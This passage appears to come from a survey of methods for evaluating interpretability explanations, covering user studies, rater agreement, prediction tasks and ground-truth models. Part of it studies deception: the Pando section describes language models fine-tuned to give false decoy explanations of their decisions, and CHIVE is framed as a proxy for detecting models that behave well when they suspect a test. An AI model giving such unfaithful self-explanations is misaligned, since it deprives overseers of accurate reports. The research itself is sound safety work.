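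Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. Participants were about as confident that these scrambled explanations were reasonable as they were about the real ones, and they considered the model equally ready for use. However, they had less confidence in the model when the charts were scrambled, so they had not missed the change entirely. Depending on the type of chart, only 2 to 6 percent could accurately describe what the scores meant, and about half did not understand them at all.

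More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also slightly less confident that the explanations were reasonable (correlation of −0.17). These analyses were exploratory, and individuals varied widely. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no "red flags" in scrambled charts.

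A later experiment casts more doubt on whether experience protects people. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those given static charts from explanation tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without such tools, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem, and in exploratory analyses neither did prior experience. The researchers think people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough.

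Other results are more encouraging about the tools, but they don't show that expertise helps. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of ten practitioners used an explanation tool successfully, even though they struggled with background concepts such as how common each category was to begin with. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), experts on image networks and laypeople used example images to predict which of two pictures would strongly activate part of a network. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them was not significant.

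Most of these participants used explanation tools rather than inventing them. Interpretability researchers might do better, especially with a method whose failures they have studied, but these experiments did not test them as a separate group.

### Strict raters and discriminating raters

Experts often give lower ratings than beginners, which can look like better judgment. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as which parts respond to smiling faces. The system stores statistics about each part in structured records called Manifestation Units, and a language model writes answers from these records. Nine people rated the answers about an image-generating network and nine rated those about an image classifier, on scales from 1 to 5. For correctness,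 experts gave the answers about the image generator an average of 3.63, and beginners gave them 4.29. For the image classifier, the averages were 3.72 and 4.45.

Chouman and colleagues regard this as appropriate skepticism. But a rater can be strict without being able to tell good explanations from bad ones, as these invented averages show:

| Rater | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations | Difference |
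|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Strict expert | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Discriminating expert | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The strict expert rates every explanation 0.7 points lower than the beginner does but separates the two kinds of explanation no better. Only the difference in the last column would help someone choose between tools. Chouman and colleagues did not plant false answers among the real ones, so their ratings cannot show whether this difference was larger for experts than for beginners.

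The beginners may have been closer to the truth. More than 94 percent of the system's answers passed a separate automatic check of whether their quoted facts matched the stored records. That check did not test whether the records described the network faithfully, so the experts may have had other good reasons for their lower scores.

### What agreement on a panel shows

A panel can reduce the effect of individual errors if its members judge independently. If each of nine raters has a 70 percent chance of correctly judging whether an explanation is faithful, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. To keep errors unrelated, raters should record their judgments before discussing them so that one confident member can't influence everyone else.

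Agreement statistics show how consistent the raters are. Krippendorff's alpha, for example, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the study by Chouman and colleagues, alpha averaged 0.02 for one system and −0.01 for the other. They argue that the raters were nevertheless consistent in practice, because 76 to 78 percent of pairs of ratings differed by at most one point. They attribute the low alpha to the experts' lower scores overall.

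However, raters who ignored the explanations could agree just as often. Suppose they choose their ratings at random, giving 2 points 5 percent of the time, 3 points 20 percent, 4 points 40 percent and 5 points 35 percent. Their average is 4.05, close to the averages in the study. Two such raters give the same score with probability

0.05² + 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.35² = 0.325

and scores within one point of each other with probability 0.785. The real raters gave the same score 32 percent of the time. This does not mean that they answered at random. If all the answers were about equally good, there would be few differences to agree on. But the high rate of near agreement is no evidence of consistent judgment.

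High agreement would not have shown that the ratings were accurate either, because raters who share a bias can agree and be wrong. Suppose two film critics judge 20 heat maps of the film-review program, half highlighting "disappointed" and half highlighting "Iran". Both approve the "disappointed" maps and reject the "Iran" maps, so they agree perfectly. If the program reacted to "Iran" every time, they are wrong about all 20. Adding more critics would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate. If a shared bias leaves each of nine raters with only a 30 percent chance of being right, the majority is right only 10 percent of the time.

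The doctors who trusted heat maps that highlighted the right region probably share a bias of this kind, since they learned the same medicine. Panelists with different backgrounds are less likely to all make the same mistake. Blinding, or hiding which tool produced each explanation, removes another shared influence, such as the reputation that impressed some of the data scientists. It cannot remove a preference for familiar content, because raters still see the content.

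Organizers can measure the remaining bias by including explanations they know to be wrong, such as the scrambled charts, without telling the panel which ones are wrong. They can then report the gap between the ratings of real and false explanations instead of the average rating. The false ones should look plausible to the panel, since doctors would easily reject a heat map of the wrong organ.

Experts can also contribute by looking for counterexamples. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that replaces part of the heart in one patient's scan with the same part from another patient's and reruns the model. A doctor expects high blood pressure to thicken the muscle of the heart's left ventricle, so one useful test is whether a thinner muscle makes the model less likely to predict high blood pressure. Two medical experts found the tool helpful but worried that some of the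 combined hearts could not occur in a real patient.

In this procedure, experts use their knowledge to choose what to test, and the model's output determines the result. The choice of tests still depends on who is on the panel. Film critics might replace only "disappointed" in the review, whereas someone who knows that programs pick up accidental patterns from their training data would also replace "Iran".

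## Prediction tasks

Researchers can also use a prediction task, in which people read explanations of a model and then predict its output for a given input. The researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual output. Someone who has seen the heat map that highlights "disappointed" will probably expect the film-review program to still classify the review as negative when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". The classification changes to positive, so this reader is wrong, however convincing the heat map was. A reader who has seen "Iran" highlighted is more likely to predict the change.

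In a prediction task, people say what the model will do next instead of rating the explanation, so an explanation gets no direct credit for sounding plausible. Plausibility can still affect the results indirectly, because a reader who finds a faithful explanation absurd may ignore it when predicting.

### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Forward simulation accuracy is the share of new inputs for which a reader correctly predicts the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. In counterfactual prediction, the reader predicts whether a stated change to an input would change the model's behavior.

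Counterfactual questions can expose errors that forward simulation misses. A reader who applied the misleading explanations of the bail program would score well on ordinary cases. But if a question changed only a defendant's race, the program might change its prediction, while a reader using an explanation that left race out would predict no change.

Uplift is the part of a reader's accuracy that the explanation adds:

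uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Measuring how much explanations improve people's predictions requires a baseline group, or a baseline round, without explanations. Suppose a model labels 90 percent of film reviews correctly. A person who can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict about 90 percent of the model's outputs just by giving the correct label. If people with explanations score 92 percent, the uplift is 2 points, but it would appear to be 42 points if they were compared with random guessing, which scores 50 percent. Researchers can also choose equal numbers of inputs that the model gets right and wrong, so that always giving the correct label does no better than guessing.

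### Students who predicted the same model twice

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first tests of this kind that combined a baseline with balanced inputs. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two models, one that labeled film reviews as positive or negative and one that used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000.

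In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one.

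Students never had to predict the output for an input that an explanation had covered, because some explanations display the answer. They also had to answer every question, because an explanation that applies to only a few inputs would look good if students could skip the others.

The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to a few words or facts, and Anchor states a condition under which the output will very probably stay the same. The prototype method shows the most similar example the model has learned, and the decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips. The composite combines all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes. The first two columns of numbers combine both kinds of test, and the last two separate the same answers by kind of test.

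| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Before seeing any explanation, students correctly predicted about 63 percent of model outputs for reviews and 71 percent for census records. Most explanations led to little detectable improvement, although the confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points in each direction. Even if no explanation helped, about one in 20 comparisons would reach significance by chance.

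Students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The composite got some of the highest ratings, 4.5 for reviews and 5.1 for census records, but did not clearly improve students' predictions. Hase and Bansal then checked whether students predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records. They found no evidence that ratings predict accuracy, but acknowledge that they have not ruled out a link, and ratings would be quite informative if the true figure were near 5 points per step.

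In one of the failures, a short explanation was right but still didn't help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output turned negative. Anchor's whole explanation of the original output was the word "bittersweet". Students could infer from this that the review would probably stay positive as long as the word was there, but not what would happen without it. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

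LIME did better on the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Its positive weights for "funny" and "moment" plus the starting value came to 1.04, and its weight for "sucks" was −0.23. The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" and kept the two positive words, so the weights implied that the output would stay positive. The output stayed positive, as five of six students who saw LIME or prototype explanations predicted, up from three of six.

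### Faithfulness scores that do not predict uplift

Everyone in that study answered without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and gave each participant only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested six kinds of heat map on three image models. The first model told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second told apart two families of leaves that laypeople find hard to distinguish. The third had often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

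Participants studied five images with the model's outputs and heat maps, then predicted its outputs on seven new images, and repeated this twice. The new images had no heat maps, so participants could not read the answer from a heat map. One group saw no heat maps at all. Another saw placebo maps that showed what stands out in each image, computed without using the model.

Colin and colleagues divide the two accuracies instead of subtracting them. For huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 82.5 percent over the three sessions, and people without heat maps averaged 61.6 percent. The score is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. A score of 1 means no uplift, and asterisks again mark significant differences from the baseline.

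| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heat maps helped people with the first two models but not with the fox model. Colin and colleagues compared people's scores with Deletion, a common metric that measures how far the model's confidence falls as the most important pixels are erased. Deletion did not predict which heat maps helped people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best on Deletion.

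Faithfulness may still help readers. Less correct heat maps lowered accuracy in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, so the problem may be the Deletion metric. Colin and colleagues mention a known flaw in such metrics. Researchers must replace the deleted pixels with something, and their choice favors heat-map methods that use the same replacement internally. The comparison also included only six methods on each model.

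They also tested simplicity, using the size of a compressed heat map as a rough measure of its description length. For huskies and wolves, the simplest heat maps were the most useful. The result for leaves was unclear, and complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

A better explanation of that failure is that heat maps show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A heat map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the model responds to their width or to their pointed tips. Heat maps improved people's predictions less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike. Even a perfectly faithful heat map would omit this information, so a low score in a prediction task can mean that the format leaves out what readers need.

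### Choosing among four explanations

People who see one prediction with one explanation tend to look for reasons to believe it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured this confirmation bias and tried to reduce it, using 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the agreement task, participants saw an image, one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four different predictions about the same image and chose the one they thought was right, so they had to reject three even if all four seemed convincing.

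The main studies used bird photographs, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to parts of earlier images. The last column covers only images the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25 percent there.

| Method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Right prediction picked out of four |
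|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

In the agreement task, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Grad-CAM seemed to help little in this task, since people accepted right predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. It did best when participants had to choose among four species, but their accuracy fell from 71.2 percent on images the model had classified correctly to 26.4 percent on images it had misclassified. Participants probably tended to find the heat map for the model's chosen species the most convincing, even when the model was wrong.

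Picking the right species tests whether people can catch the model's errors. To test whether people can predict the model's choice, Kim and colleagues also asked which species it had chosen. BagNet always chooses the species with the most strongly colored heat map, so the answer was visible on the screen. Participants still identified it only 50 percent of the time when the model was right and 30 percent when it was wrong.

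The study compares these results with guessing and has no group without explanations, because Kim and colleagues reason that people with neither species names nor explanations would have no basis for answering. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the numbers that prototype models use to reach a decision. Kim and colleagues had left out such details because participants in pilot studies found the full explanations overwhelming. The scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree therefore apply to simplified versions of their explanations.

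Participants' sense of understanding hardly depended on how well they did until they saw their results. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 out of 5 before the task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once they knew their score.

### What complexity costs the reader

Prediction tasks don't reward an explanation for sounding plausible, but they can still favor simple explanations, which take readers less effort to apply. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this effort in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Participants saw if-then rules that determined which foods or medicines suited an alien. They predicted the recommendation for a given alien, checked a suggested recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation. The rules shown were the entire model, so they were perfectly faithful, and any extra difficulty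 came only from their complexity.

Each additional line of rules added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new concept they had to work out, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. People also found the more complex rules harder to use. But the study found no statistically significant effect on accuracy for any kind of complexity.

Lage and colleagues suspect that participants took longer instead of making more errors because the instructions put accuracy before speed. They also excluded more than half of the 900 recruits, mostly for failing practice questions. Less patient or less capable readers might have made more mistakes.

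A hurried prediction task could favor a simple explanation over a more faithful one. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers who finish applying a detailed explanation predict 95 percent of outputs correctly, but half of the readers lose patience and guess between two answers. Average accuracy would be 72.5 percent, compared with 80 percent for a simple explanation that everyone finishes applying.

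Detailed explanation: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

Simple explanation: 0.80

When participants are hurried, the simple explanation scores higher, although the detailed one is better for anyone who takes the time to use it. This is the right result if the intended readers are equally hurried, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the simple explanation is more faithful. Reporting response times along with accuracy, or repeating the task with more time, would help show whether the simple explanation scored higher because it is more faithful or because participants were hurried.

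However, a short rule doesn't always make behavior easier to predict. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people saw an algorithm's feed of political posts, with no explanation of the algorithm, and predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They predicted even algorithms based on large language models well if the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would. Some algorithms that only counted words were nearly unpredictable because they failed one of these conditions.

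A person can predict whether a language model will call a post political without knowing anything about how it decides. High accuracy shows that the person has a usable picture of the model's behavior, but that picture may have little to do with the model's internal computation. When a model behaves as people expect, they will predict it well without an explanation, so even an excellent explanation can improve their accuracy only a little.

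### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

People usually read an AI's explanation while making a decision of their own, and they can ignore it. They rarely read one to predict what the AI will do. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these two situations using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four similar meals for which the AI had fat-content data. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

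In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, other people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. Of them, 65 saw both types of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
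| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet the decision makers were better at catching the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

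The researchers suggest that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants in the prediction experiment had to study the explanations, and they found the ingredients more demanding than the similar meals. Participants making decisions could skip that work and may have been impressed by a list of ingredients without checking it. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention, as the prediction task did.

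The result is stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against relying on prediction scores. Prediction accuracy was the same for both types, so it would not have led anyone to choose the worse one, but it would have missed the 15-point difference in how often decision makers were right when the AI was wrong. A designer who wants people to catch errors has to test that directly. The study can't show how faithfulness affects decisions, because the explanations did not describe a real model.

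### Editing real prompts to get an answer key

The models in these experiments chose between a few categories. A chatbot can surprise its users in countless ways, and researchers seldom know why. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE that finds such behaviors and writes counterfactual questions about them. It works in four steps:

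1. A language model under study, the target, answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second language model reads the answers, flags an unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a given answer shows it.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 different ways to find the cause. After each edit the target answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behavior occurs.
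4. An AI judge checks how well these experiments support the proposed cause. Only well-supported investigations enter the evaluation.

In one case, the target was Google's Gemma-3-27B and the prompt contained a code function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names suggest the limits of a range, and they apparently influenced Gemma's answers more than the arithmetic did.

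CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It labels a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drops everything in between. Applied to other edits from the same investigation, the thresholds give these labels:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error | Change in points | Label |
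|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | – |
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | −43 | Dropped |
| Add a comment on what the inputs do | 73% | −13 | False |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% | +7 | False |

The gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that a claim is mislabeled by chance. If the true rate is 50 percent before and after an edit, the difference between the rates in two sets of 30 answers has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 13 points. A change of 15 points could therefore easily be noise, but a change of 50 almost certainly isn't. The false claims are also reasonable guesses, because the agent thought each one was worth testing.

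### No uplift from three tools

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test tools that read a model's activations. An AI agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had nothing else. In the others it could consult one tool up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
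- A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features with their labels.

The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment. The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma and gives the chance that a predictor assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

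| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's performance, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Without the baseline, a score of 0.81 with a sparse autoencoder would have looked like a success. The result was the same for a second target model, for the full set of claims before quality filtering, and after another AI worked overnight to improve how the predictor used the tools.

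The tools failed mainly because they describe what is active without stating what causes what. For each of 479 true claims, an AI judge searched the natural-language descriptions for the cause and found it stated explicitly for only three. Weaker hints were common, but most of the information in them was already in the conversation.

The descriptions could also mislead. In an earlier run, Gemma had to look up a streaming channel that the user had not named, and it chose "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had simply picked a celebrity. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change eliminated the behavior.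 Scoring by prediction did not prevent the plausible explanation from misleading the predictor, but it counted the error against the tool.

### When the reader is an AI

CHIVE's predictors are AI agents, so its uplift scores measure how much a tool helps an agent rather than a person. An agent can read a long explanation with little effort, so this test probably favors brevity less than a test with hurried people would. An agent such as Opus 4.8 also knows a great deal about how language models behave, as its baseline shows. The same tools might help a person who knows less, or mislead them more. CHIVE doesn't show which, because no people made predictions in it.

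AI predictors may also succeed without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of programs that sort texts into categories. Half of the texts were ones the program had sorted wrongly, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50 percent. On several datasets, predictors that were given only the task and the category names scored above 70 percent. Even a predictor that matched every correct output would have to match 40 percent of the program's mistakes to reach 70 percent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Apparently, the texts that were hard for the program were also hard for the predictors.

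Heat maps, written reasons and lists of concepts then did little to improve predictions. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked dentists to "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave only academic words, such as "Professor", as evidence against the dentist category. Predictors scored 71.2 percent with both methods.

Researchers can hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_0", which forces the predictor to learn from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues found that a dummy explanation then beat every real method. The dummy only stated that Class_0 meant "surgeon", which revealed the hidden name but not how the program worked. They recommend including this dummy as a control, using several predictors and choosing more of the inputs that the program gets wrong.

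They tested only fairly small predictors, with up to 15 billion weights, that did not reason before answering. The shortcut is also less direct in CHIVE, where solving the user's task does not answer the question. CHIVE's predictors did take the tools into account, since each tool changed 8 to 16 percent of Opus's answers, usually toward "this edit has no effect".

Uplift also depends on how capable the predictor is. Karvonen and colleagues trained two language models to explain their own unexpected behaviors, and gave the explanations to five predictors of different strengths. The explanations helped the weaker predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which made the stronger predictors less accurate. An uplift score therefore applies only to the predictor it was measured with, and researchers who want to know whether explanations help people have to test people.

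The finding about the three tools is also limited to behaviors that someone can switch on or off by editing a prompt, because CHIVE covers only those. Anyone who can make the edit doesn't need the tool. The same tools had given uplift in tests with hidden behaviors trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues regard CHIVE as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected it was being tested, which no edit would answer.

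## Models whose workings are known in advance

Researchers can also test explanations on a ground-truth model, which they build to contain a rule or behavior chosen in advance. They then score each explanation by how well it matches that rule or behavior.

Suppose researchers want to build a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and relies on the word "Iran". They add the word to many negative reviews in the training data and to no positive ones. After training, they insert "Iran" into new positive reviews, and the program labels nearly all of them negative. They also confirm that deleting "disappointed" doesn't change the output. A heat map that highlights "disappointed" is therefore wrong, even if everyone who evaluates it finds it convincing. The two checks matter as much as the change to the training data, because a network can learn something other than what the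 data was meant to teach.

Baer and colleagues knew how the classifier in their heat-map experiment worked because they invented it. To get a real network whose workings they know, researchers can compile a program into its weights, plant a shortcut in its training data, or fine-tune a finished model (train it further on a narrow set of examples).

### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, without any training on data. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has four layers. The second marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not, and the third averages these marks over the text so far. The first and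 last layers do nothing, so any explanation that gives them a role is wrong.

The workings of these compiled networks are known with certainty, but the networks are less realistic than trained ones. Tracr reserves a separate part of the network's internal space for each variable, whereas trained networks seem to represent many features in the same space. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. A tool might do well on such a network just by listing the nonzero parts.

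Gupta and colleagues therefore train small networks to carry out the compiled programs step by step. They assign each step to a component of the network, then run the network on one input while swapping in that component's activations from another. If the component is assigned to mark "x" tokens, the swap should change the network's output exactly as swapping the marks would change the program's output, and training penalizes any difference.

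An earlier version of this training stopped there, which allowed the other components to contribute to the computation. In one example, a network should compute 3x + 2 using one of its three components. It gets every answer right and the chosen component passes the swap test, but the other two components also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues fix this by also swapping the unassigned components and penalizing any change in the output.

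They built 86 such networks and used 16 of them to compare five tools that search for a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. One tool, ACDC, intervenes on connections to see which matter. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which parts of the network it can mask. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand, found little difference between the two. On the networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A third tool, which estimates each connection's influence from gradients, did about as well as ACDC.

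The way the researchers built the networks may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every swap test, which could have put some gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. The researchers also acknowledge that the planted circuits, which serve as the answer key, may not be "entirely true", because components outside them affected the output when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of swapping them. However, many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

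These networks test only tools that find circuits. *FIND* (2023) offers a similar test for written explanations. An AI interpreter tries inputs on a function whose structure the researchers know, then writes a description of the function. The researchers can compare that description with others or use it to simulate the function.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image models trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. One shortcut was a hospital tag, which they pasted onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could recognize this category by the tag alone. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

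To check that a model relied on the tag, the researchers added the tag to images the model had placed in other categories and counted how many it then reclassified into the tagged category. They called a model faulty if it reclassified more than 85 percent. A normal model had to stay below 10 percent for every shortcut.

When a dog photograph contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it, whether or not the model used it. The researchers scored each map on its visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. Across four heat-map methods, average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model and from 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal model, which ignored the tag. A reader who saw the tag highlighted would have found it convincing that the model was flawed, but the highlighting was almost no evidence of that.

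Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
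|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned never clearly rejected the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered their median answer from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Influential training images lowered the median for both the faulty and the normal model, so they made people warier without helping them tell the two apart.

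Only the group given both a warning and concept scores, which measure how much the output depends on a user-defined concept, had a median below 3 for the faulty model. In practice, concept scores require someone to first suspect the shortcut, such as a hospital tag, and define a concept for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective.

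### A planted rule with a planted explanation

None of these models explains itself in words. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted both a rule and an explanation of it, which was sometimes false. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no about cases described by ten facts. For example, a model might have to say whether to buy a car, given its brand, price, horsepower and seven other facts. A decision tree that uses one to four of these facts determines the right answer.

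The researchers trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of three topics, four tree sizes and three kinds of explanation. They kept only models that answered correctly more than 95 percent of the time. A third of the models learned to explain their answers with the real rule, a third learned to explain them with a decoy rule that shares no facts with the real one, and a third learned only to answer.

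One example concerns possible policy violations by an AI system. The planted rule depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. A faithful model outputs "yes" with the explanation that oversight is low, logging is off, and the risk score is above 70. A misleading model gives the same answer with the explanation that the user is unauthorized, the request's complexity is above 80, and the user's trust score is below 50.

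Both explanations list three conditions, and all six are true of the case. The false explanation may be more plausible, since an unauthorized user with a low trust score sounds like a good reason to suspect a violation, and a panel could easily prefer it. But none of its three conditions appears in the planted rule, so it scores zero out of three whatever the panel thinks. A prediction task would also expose it. Someone who believed it would expect a different answer for an authorized user with a high trust score, but a model that follows the planted rule would still answer yes.

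Zhong and colleagues compared interpretability tools by giving an AI agent ten cases with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for those cases. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that they predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten cases | Model gives no explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
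|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

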